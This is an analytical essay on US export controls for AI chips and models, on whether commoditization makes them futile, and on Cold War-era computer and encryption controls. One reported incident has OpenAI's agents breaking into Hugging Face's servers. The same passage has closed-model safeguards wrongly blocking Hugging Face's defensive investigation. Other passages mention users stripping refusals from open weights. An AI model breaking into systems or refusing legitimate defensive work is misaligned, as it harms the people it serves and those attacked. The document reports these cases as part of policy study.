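# When does commoditization make denying AI chips and models futile?

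## Chips, model weights and the controls on both

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised computer chips, and a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of the best ones. Governments have used that bottleneck to keep the strongest AI away from countries and people they distrust. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, usually with a presumption of refusal. In June 2026 it applied the same legal powers to two AI models for just under three weeks. *Denial* means any measure intended to keep chips, models or access to a model from a chosen target.

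A control is *futile* when its target can get something nearly as good elsewhere, so that the control no longer changes what the target can do by enough to matter. Some trends in AI, such as the spread of free models that anyone may download, seem to be moving controls toward that point. How far they do so depends on what a model consists of and how much hardware it takes to make and run one.

### Training a model and running it

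Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights start random. In *training*, the developer has the network make predictions about an enormous quantity of text or other data (a language model predicts the next piece of text) and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

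The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no public model that had reached that level by the following February. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a single H100 would need some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size Amazon's cloud division had just announced, would need about 58 days at full speed. In practice it would take longer, since no cluster keeps up its peak rate for weeks.

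Ordinary processors are poorly suited to AI because nearly all the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, while graphics processing units (GPUs) can do thousands of those multiplications at once. The chips must also move data quickly. A large model does not fit on one chip, so chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and each must read weights from memory fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. US rules have therefore covered high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) and the links between chips, as well as arithmetic speed.

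*Inference* means running the finished model to get output. It uses the same kind of chip as training because it involves the same multiplication, with the weights held fixed. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a large model took perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train one. Serving a popular product takes thousands. Before ChatGPT was released, Google put inference at 60 percent of its machine learning energy use, and Amazon's cloud division put it at 90 percent of its workload. A chip shortage can therefore prevent a large training run and constrain a mass-market service, while a small group can still run one copy of a model that somebody else trained.

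### Open weights and access through a service

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights. Customers send their text to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer, so the customers never receive the weights. Some closed models are never offered to customers.

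The difference is clearest when somebody wants to take access away. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Reassurance about how well Anthropic could stop "bad actors" from getting round the models' safeguards settled the matter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The National Law Review noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the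 most capable at the time). Lawyers disputed whether those controls can reach access to a model at all.

Such an order could not have recalled a model whose weights were already on thousands of private machines. People who hold open weights can also train them further, for instance to remove the refusals that the developer put in, but they still need chips to run the resulting model.

### Why chips are easier to withhold

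Sastry and colleagues argue that four features of the hardware make chips attractive to control. One is that large clusters are hard to hide. Amazon's 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and networking. They concede that some data centres sit underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. Chips are also *excludable*, because a chip can do only a limited amount of work at once and whoever physically has it can disconnect everyone else.

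Officials can also count and rate chips. The US rating, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, according to the National Law Review (2026), so it counts as somewhat more than two H100s. Analysts add up mixed stocks of chips in the same way, as *H100-equivalents*.

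The remaining feature is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuit patterns. A government with leverage over a few companies therefore has leverage over nearly the whole supply. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the United States built that leverage by claiming jurisdiction over certain chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and by negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machinery with its own.

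A model's weights are a file, and a trillion of them stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copies work as well as the original, and nobody can count them. Sastry and colleagues therefore group trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and so inherently hard to control. While only one company has the file, a government can still try to control it by requiring good security or forbidding its transfer abroad, but it permanently loses that chance once the weights are published or stolen.

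### The forms that denial takes

Measures against the spread of AI come in five main forms:

- Under chip export licensing, a seller must get the government's permission before it ships chips above a set performance level, or the machinery for making them, to certain countries.
- Limits on renting chips abroad stop a target from using, over the internet, chips that it may not buy, and the United States adopted a rule of this kind in November 2026.
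- Licensing of weights requires a company to get permission before it sends the weights of a closed model abroad, as the United States demanded in a January 2025 rule that it soon declined to enforce.
- With restricted release, the developer of a closed model admits only chosen users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, it offered only to a select group of organisations in a cybersecurity project.
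- Action against *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, consists mostly of developers forbidding it in their terms of use and closing the accounts of customers they suspect of it.

Governments impose the licences, and companies mostly decide on the other controls, but this division has become less clear. Ghaffary and Eastland report that in June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the Trump administration had approved.

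The chip controls are the oldest, dating from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department banned sales of the most important AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to Chinese organisations and restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. On 17 October 2023 the department changed its thresholds to cover those chips too, and the next month Nvidia announced another substitute, the H20. On 2 December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing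 scheme for most of the world, but in May, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved sales to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200. On 15 January 2026 the department moved chips of that class from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, while a 25 percent tariff applied to them as they passed through the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports a Commerce official telling a House committee that Nvidia had still sold none there by 24 February 2026. The rule on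 rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

China has been the main target throughout these changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, said the 2022 and 2023 controls restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Morrison Foerster describes the whole series as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for developing and deploying frontier models. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the think tank CSIS, describes how the Biden-era controls expanded from chips to the tools for making them, and then to the components of those tools.

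*Nonproliferation* is denial that seeks to keep a dangerous ability from spreading beyond a small group, permanently or for as long as possible. Its advocates worry mainly about criminals and terrorists rather than rival states. Official documents can raise both concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), refers to "malicious actors" who might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons or to mount cyberattacks. But a state that wants to rival American AI companies needs tens of thousands of chips, whereas a criminal group may need only one capable model and the hardware to run it.

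### Commoditization

*Commoditization* is the process by which many sellers come to offer a product at nearly equal quality, so that its price falls towards cost and no single seller can keep buyers from getting it. The owner of the ibuprofen patent, for example, could once decide who else made the drug. Today many manufacturers sell the same tablet for pennies, and a customer refused by one pharmacist can buy it from another. The same pharmacist may also stock a new cancer drug that only one company makes and sells at a very high price, and the low price of ibuprofen doesn't show how easy that drug is to get.

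Three signs suggest that AI models may be becoming commodities. The first is a short *lag*, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. If the lag is a few months, a buyer without access to the closed model can wait for an open-weight model that matches it. The second is a fall in the price of using AI, which providers usually quote per million *tokens* (pieces of words). The third is a fall in the cost of training a model of a given ability. Part of that fall comes from hardware. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on a GPU doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. The rest comes from *algorithmic efficiency*, which improves when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less training compute.

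Chips could also become a commodity if Chinese manufacturers matched Nvidia in both quality and volume. Smuggled or rented chips could have much the same effect for a buyer in China if they supplied enough computing power at a tolerable price. Export licences would then fail even if training a frontier model still took tens of thousands of chips.

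## What denial is meant to achieve

Whether a control is futile depends on its goal, since a control that fails at one goal may still achieve another. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the US chip controls. Officials first cited Chinese military uses and human rights abuses. She found these reasons an odd fit for the controls, because drones carry much smaller chips than data centres use, and face or speech recognition does not need a giant cluster. Officials then said the aim was to limit China's ability to build very advanced AI, which she thought made the most sense. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was describing victory over China as a larger share of the chip market, a goal that selling chips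 to China would serve.

Market share is not an aim of denial at all. Four other aims are, and one control may serve several of them:

- *Permanent nonproliferation* keeps a dangerous ability, such as expert help with making a pathogen, from terrorists and criminals for good.
- *Delay* holds back the same kind of ability for a limited time, while governments and companies build defences against it.
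- *Compute denial* holds down the total computing power of a rival state, whatever models that state has.
- *Staying first* means reaching each new ability before a rival does and keeping the lead for as long as possible.

Chip export controls are mostly meant to deny rivals compute and keep the US ahead. The aim of the Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 is closer to delay. According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), the order created a voluntary scheme for evaluating high-risk models before release and directed agencies to harden critical infrastructure, as abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos began to spread.

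How much a capability matters also depends on who has it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Lawfare that biological capability would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower. Publishing a model that is good at virology could therefore defeat the goal of permanent nonproliferation while barely changing the balance between the United States and China.

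### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks argued for the strictest aim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation chapter is purely about keeping malicious actors away from AI that they could use to cause a catastrophe, as Toner stressed in her reply, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The paper deals separately with rivalry between great powers, which it proposes to manage by deterrence, with any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance expecting its rivals to sabotage the project.

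The chapter has three pillars, each of which blocks a different route to the ability. *Compute security* means tracking where advanced chips are and restricting where they go, partly through features in the chips' firmware (their built-in low-level software), to stop a group from training or running a model on its own chips. *Information security* means locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, to stop a group from stealing a model that somebody else trained. *AI safeguards* are technical measures, such as training a model to refuse, that make it less likely to help an attacker who turns to a commercial service.

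Safeguards work best when the developer runs the model itself. In 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

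Publishing a model also weakens the other two pillars, because nobody needs to steal it and a single copy runs on too few chips for officials to track easily. Strict nonproliferation therefore requires every developer that can build such a model, in every country, to keep it closed. Few people have campaigned for that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral about open weights. He was neutral too, although he doubted that open releases could last.

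The worry is strongest for biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that publishing models with enough biological ability would cost a large number of lives in expectation, because the necessary defences do not yet exist. Much better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce the risk, and a far higher level of biodefence would eliminate it. The argument therefore supports delaying release until those defences exist, though the delay could be very long.

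### Toner's reply and the adaptation buffer

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them today. But she rejects the conclusion that only long-term restriction can manage the danger, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls over time.

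Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, were both very hard to build at the time and are now easy to recreate.

She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced models, so it moves as models improve. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Governments have some hope of monitoring the frontier, because the newest systems need the largest clusters. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and more people can reach it every year. Preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist would not need the best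 model of 2030 if a model from 2027 could already explain how to make the pathogen.

Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the degree of enrichment, kept falling. At first inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she thinks AI does. She wrote that something that had needed a world-class cluster could often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

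Her argument covers two ways attackers could get a dangerous model, and these could take very different amounts of time. If every developer kept its dangerous models closed, attackers would have to wait until they could afford to train one, or steal one. If a single developer published the weights of such a model, attackers could get it that day and would need only the hardware to run it.

Instead of indefinite restriction, Toner proposes using the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this time the *adaptation buffer*. Her essay describes it as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, but in the interview she started it earlier, when people can forecast a specific ability with some precision. If tests show that frontier models are a year away from a dangerous ability, and open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, the earlier start gives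 defenders eighteen months to prepare instead of six.

The two ways to lengthen the buffer are better forecasting and limited nonproliferation. Forecasting can be improved through, for example, uplift trials, in which companies test how much their models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon. For nonproliferation, Toner favours the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

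She suggests using the time to, among other things, help power companies and other infrastructure providers rework their security, build the newest models into defensive software before attackers get similar ones, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that how well society can defend itself depends on the time between AI companies telling governments about a dangerous ability and malicious actors getting it. A company that used such a model internally for months before telling anyone would shorten that time.

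Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. New techniques might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, and overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she would not "particularly like our chances". Evidence from 2026 strengthens this concern. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, called current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Hospitals and power companies probably can't rebuild their systems in half a year, so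 most of any useful buffer against cyberattacks would have to come from forecasting.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, raised the harder objection that defending against engineered pandemics might prove so difficult that, in hindsight, nonproliferation would look like the only option. Toner replied that the models would proliferate anyway. Wiblin's objection gives a reason to fear that adaptation will fail, but restriction could fail too. Toner also thinks people overstate how inevitable severe misuse is. People had told her that it would be easy to poison water after treatment or to build a bomb from goods sold beyond airport security, but to her knowledge nobody had done either. That suggests people who could do great harm seldom try, though this is less reassuring for pandemics, where a single success might be enough.

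Toner limits her argument to misuse of fixed capabilities. She leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, where she has less faith in adaptation. She calls chip controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but thinks they are a much more realistic way to limit how many players can build the clusters that train frontier models, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want something close to her own policy, because when she presses them, they talk about delaying open releases by a year or two, stopping China from stealing weights, and giving defenders time.

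### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define nonproliferation as any policy that seeks to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights. They argue that governments cannot enforce such policies for long because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training costs fall.

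They also think the attempt would do harm. With fewer companies supplying models, more products would depend on the same model, and a flaw in it would expose them all. They compare this with the worms that once spread through Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on restriction would also have few other defenses if somebody leaked the weights.

Their alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would place the main defences downstream of the models, where attacks happen. In a phishing attack, for example, the criminal may ask a model only for a persuasive email, and the request looks the same whether the purpose is fraud or marketing. Mail filters and browser protections work regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons they would rely on controls over materials and equipment, which work against terrorists with or without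 AI. This is a fair point about the kind of defence needed, but screening that is adequate now might not be if AI greatly increased the number of people able to attempt an attack.

Their case is weaker against compute denial. They are right that even the high cost of training a state-of-the-art model is insignificant for a nation state, but the money doesn't help a government that cannot buy, make, rent or smuggle enough chips. Their essay also sets aside military AI, although military competition is one of the main reasons for the chip controls.

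*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the two purposes. It calls chip controls a "modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to maintain a lead. It argues that the same controls do far less to keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely accessible, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind. It acknowledges that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

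*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to the original essay from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It disputes six theses, but not the claim that nobody can enforce nonproliferation. It does dispute the assumptions that make restriction look unnecessary, such as the idea that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, so if the AI Futures Project is right, restriction would be much more useful, although no easier to enforce.

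### The futility argument

The critics' reasoning can be put as a general argument with three premises:

1. *Availability*: the target can get an ability near the frontier in spite of the control.
2. *Delay*: the control cannot postpone this by long enough to matter.
3. *Cost*: whatever the control still withholds is not worth what the control costs.

If all three premises are true, the government should drop the control. But "near" and "long enough" mean little until we know what the control is meant to achieve, and each aim depends on a different premise.

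| Aim | What the control must withhold | What decides whether it is futile |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent nonproliferation | One level of ability, for good | Availability: a single public release of a capable model is enough |
| Delay | One level of ability, until defences are ready | Delay: the time gained, compared with the time defenders need |
| Compute denial | Chips, and time on other people's chips | Availability of chips, much more than of models |
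| Staying first | Each new ability, for a while | Delay and cost: what a lead of that length is worth |

Suppose a developer publishes a model that equals the best closed one and can help a novice make a dangerous virus. That ability is now available, and no later order can withdraw it. Denial has failed if its aim was to stop the ability from spreading permanently, but it may have succeeded if its aim was to delay the spread until defences were ready. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

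Compute denial loses very little of its effect when rivals can download the same model. Suppose two rival states download it and each running copy occupies 40 chips, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate. A state with 100,000 chips can run 2,500 copies at once, while a state with a million can run 25,000. The additional copies can write software, look for security flaws, serve customers or help to develop the next model. The state with fewer chips also has less capacity to train it.

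Compute denial depends on whether the target can get the hardware elsewhere. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner suggested asking what the target will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs would achieve nothing, because the country could buy them anywhere. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines are different, because nobody could quickly start a second company to supply them. Toner thought the case for controlling such equipment was solid and the case for controlling the chips themselves more complicated.

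The goal of staying first is harder to judge. A public model that matches today's best closed one ends the lead at that level, but the leading companies may already have a better one. The value of denial then depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. It may matter a lot in cybersecurity, where whoever first has a new ability can find flaws that others have missed. Critics doubt that denial produces a lasting lead. An essay in Lawfare calls the belief that it keeps the United States ahead a "fallacy" and rejects the idea that the country can capture most of the economic gains by reserving its best models for itself.

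The drawbacks of denial also depend on its aim. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter saying that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. These companies have commercial reasons to favour open models, but a case reported by CBS News supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack. Its staff used open-weight models instead. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* also urges governments to let defensive tools spread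 widely and to abandon export controls that fail.

Controlling a fixed capability also becomes more burdensome as the control becomes less effective. When only a few companies can build a dangerous model, a government can deal with those companies. Once many groups can build or run it, the government has to police ordinary developers and computer owners, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that officials who tried to continue nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights and perhaps even access to capable commercial models. Compute denial avoids this problem because it concerns very large quantities of chips. Its burden falls mainly on chip sellers, data-centre operators and their customers, and the government does not have to start watching everyone with a gaming computer when last year's abilities become cheaper to reach.

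## When earlier export controls were judged unworkable

American officials had to decide when to stop controlling computers long before they controlled AI chips. From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts how personal computers made this requirement unenforceable, as manufacturers worldwide produced millions of small machines and sold them through many dealers. In January 1985, the department lifted controls on the first wave of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT.

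That left supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese firms made and which the two governments had agreed in 1984 to control together. By the early 1990s a good workstation could match a supercomputer from a few years before, so its maker might suddenly need supercomputer licences. The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned Goodman and his colleagues at Stanford University to work out, in about three months, where to set the control threshold.

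### The two bounds

Goodman and colleagues started from three premises that must all hold if a control on computers is to make sense:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and people can solve them only badly, or not at all, without one.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

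If either of the first two fails, there is no reason for the control. If the third fails, the government can't carry it out, however good the reason. They thought all three had held during the Cold War and wanted to know whether that was still true.

Officials rated each computer in Mtops, millions of theoretical operations per second. The study looked for a rating at which all three premises were true. If there was none, the government could not set a workable threshold.

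The *lower bound* is the rating below which control cannot work. It is the rating of the best machine that officials and sellers could no longer track or of the best machine that countries of concern already had, whichever is higher. Whether anyone can track a machine depends on its size, its age, its entry price, how many units are in use, whether dealers sell it, and how easily an owner can upgrade it. By most of these measures, the Silicon Graphics Challenge was hard to track. Several thousand were in use, and the company sold them through a large network of third parties. A customer could buy a small one below the control line for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed. That gave a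 lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, which they expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The *upper bound* depends on what the control is supposed to prevent. The researchers asked people who ran military applications for the smallest computer they could manage with. One group of research and weapons-design applications began at around 7,000 Mtops. A group of applications used in military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, began at around 10,000 Mtops.

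An export control threshold makes sense only above the performance of machines a government cannot control and below the performance needed by the least demanding application that matters. In mid-1995 that range ran from about 5,000 to 7,000 Mtops. A threshold of 3,000 would have burdened American sellers while buyers in China got the same machines through resellers, and a threshold of 12,000 would have released the computers needed for both groups of applications. A government could choose the bottom of the range to control as much as it could, or the top, just under the least demanding application. It could also go higher if the market for the extra machines was large and few applications would be lost.

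This range closes over time, because the best uncontrollable machine keeps improving while the computing needed for a given application doesn't grow. That need tends to shrink as programmers find better methods. Toner's fixed-capability target behaves in the same way. The study forecast that the lower bound would pass the first group of applications by about 1997 and the second before 2000. Only new applications with larger needs could keep the range open. The researchers conjectured that most national security applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by the end of the decade. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still found the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to name an application that was extremely important, that a country of concern would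 pursue, and that a controllable computer would make much easier.

### How the thresholds rose

The performance level above which an exporter needed a licence changed repeatedly over the next few years, mostly upward and in ever larger steps. The table shows these changes, using figures from Goodman and colleagues and from McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers, and the figures from that year on are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

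| Date | Licence line (Mtops) | What drove the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | A new agreement with Japan replaced a list of named machines with a performance figure |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations were passing the old line, and the Clinton administration wanted more exports (it had sought 2,000, but Japan objected) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | The Stanford study's finding that machines below this level were, or soon would be, uncontrollable |
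| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Faster computers in wide circulation |
| During 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 | The same, and the separate military line disappeared |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left to apply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Intel's Itanium chip, 32 of which made a popular server rated at about that level |

From 1996 to 2002, the performance threshold above which computers exported to civilian users in China needed a licence rose about 27-fold, doubling roughly every fifteen months. By 2004 ordinary new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule.

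The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the 1996 decision and found that it rested on much less than a measurement of what had become uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The study's estimates of how many units made tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it had not calculated what tracking would cost. The executive branch had also raised the line without assessing what China or Russia could do with faster computers. Officials could not explain why they had kept a 2,000 Mtops line for military buyers when their own key study put everything under 4,000 beyond control.

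GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" means. GAO asked whether China could buy a comparable computer from a non-American supplier, and found that above 2,000 Mtops it mostly could not. The only global competitors were three Japanese companies, and Japan had similar controls. India's and Russia's own machines reached about 2,000 Mtops and China's about 2,500, although China claimed 13,000 for its latest. Commerce called GAO's test an outdated Cold War concept and argued that American machines were already so widespread that buyers did not need a foreign substitute.

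These positions are compatible, because a target with no other supplier can still get the controlled product through a dealer in a third country. This happened when 17 computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. But a few leaks don't show that control had failed altogether. When GAO asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded exported machines past the limits, the agencies had none.

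Raising the threshold probably also harmed security somewhat. In June 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, particularly under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could make good use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops. A country building its first crude bomb needed no more than a personal computer.

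*Clustering*, the linking of many ordinary computers to work on one problem, made Mtops unworkable as a basis for control. GAO's December 2000 report *Export Controls* called the control of individual machines ineffective because people had built clusters rated at up to 70,000 Mtops from uncontrolled parts, while the licence threshold for countries of concern was 28,000. Goodman and colleagues had anticipated this but refused to let clusters set the lower bound, because the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange results. A cluster's rating therefore overstated its performance on some, but not all, of the applications that mattered.

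By 2001 GAO, the think tank CSIS and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board had all recommended dropping Mtops. Clinton wanted to end the controls on computers altogether, but a 1997 law required him to keep them, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a new measure based on trillions of operations per second. Computer controls outlasted the official judgment that they didn't work, perhaps partly because they had come to cost so little. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the value of all licence applications to export computer equipment, technology and software to China in fiscal 2004 at $35 million.

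### Encryption

Export controls on encryption were also judged unworkable, but more abruptly. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Someone without the key can try every possibility, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an ordinary university's computers to search in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Until the end of 1996 the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and in practice software companies could freely sell abroad only versions with keys of about 40 bits.

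The software industry objected that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues reported finding 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. This is much better evidence of foreign availability than anyone offered for computers, because it consists of specific products that buyers could get from sellers outside American jurisdiction. But the count doesn't measure how good each product was or how many people used it.

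In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government buyers after a single technical review, except in a few countries that Washington accused of sponsoring terrorism. Publishers of publicly available source code could skip the review and only had to notify the government. Foreign products were only one of the pressures behind this change, so it would be wrong to credit the Hoffman survey alone with ending the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although it later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. Online commerce also needed strong encryption for both buyers and sellers.

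### Foreign availability in law

US law has a formal procedure for this kind of argument. The 1979 Export Administration Act, the version GAO used, described foreign availability as a situation in which controlled destinations can get an item without restriction from outside the United States, in enough quantity and of comparable enough quality to make the control ineffective. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations turns that into four things to show:

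- The target can actually obtain the item.
- The source is not American.
- The quality is comparable to that of the controlled American item.
- There is enough of it to defeat the control.

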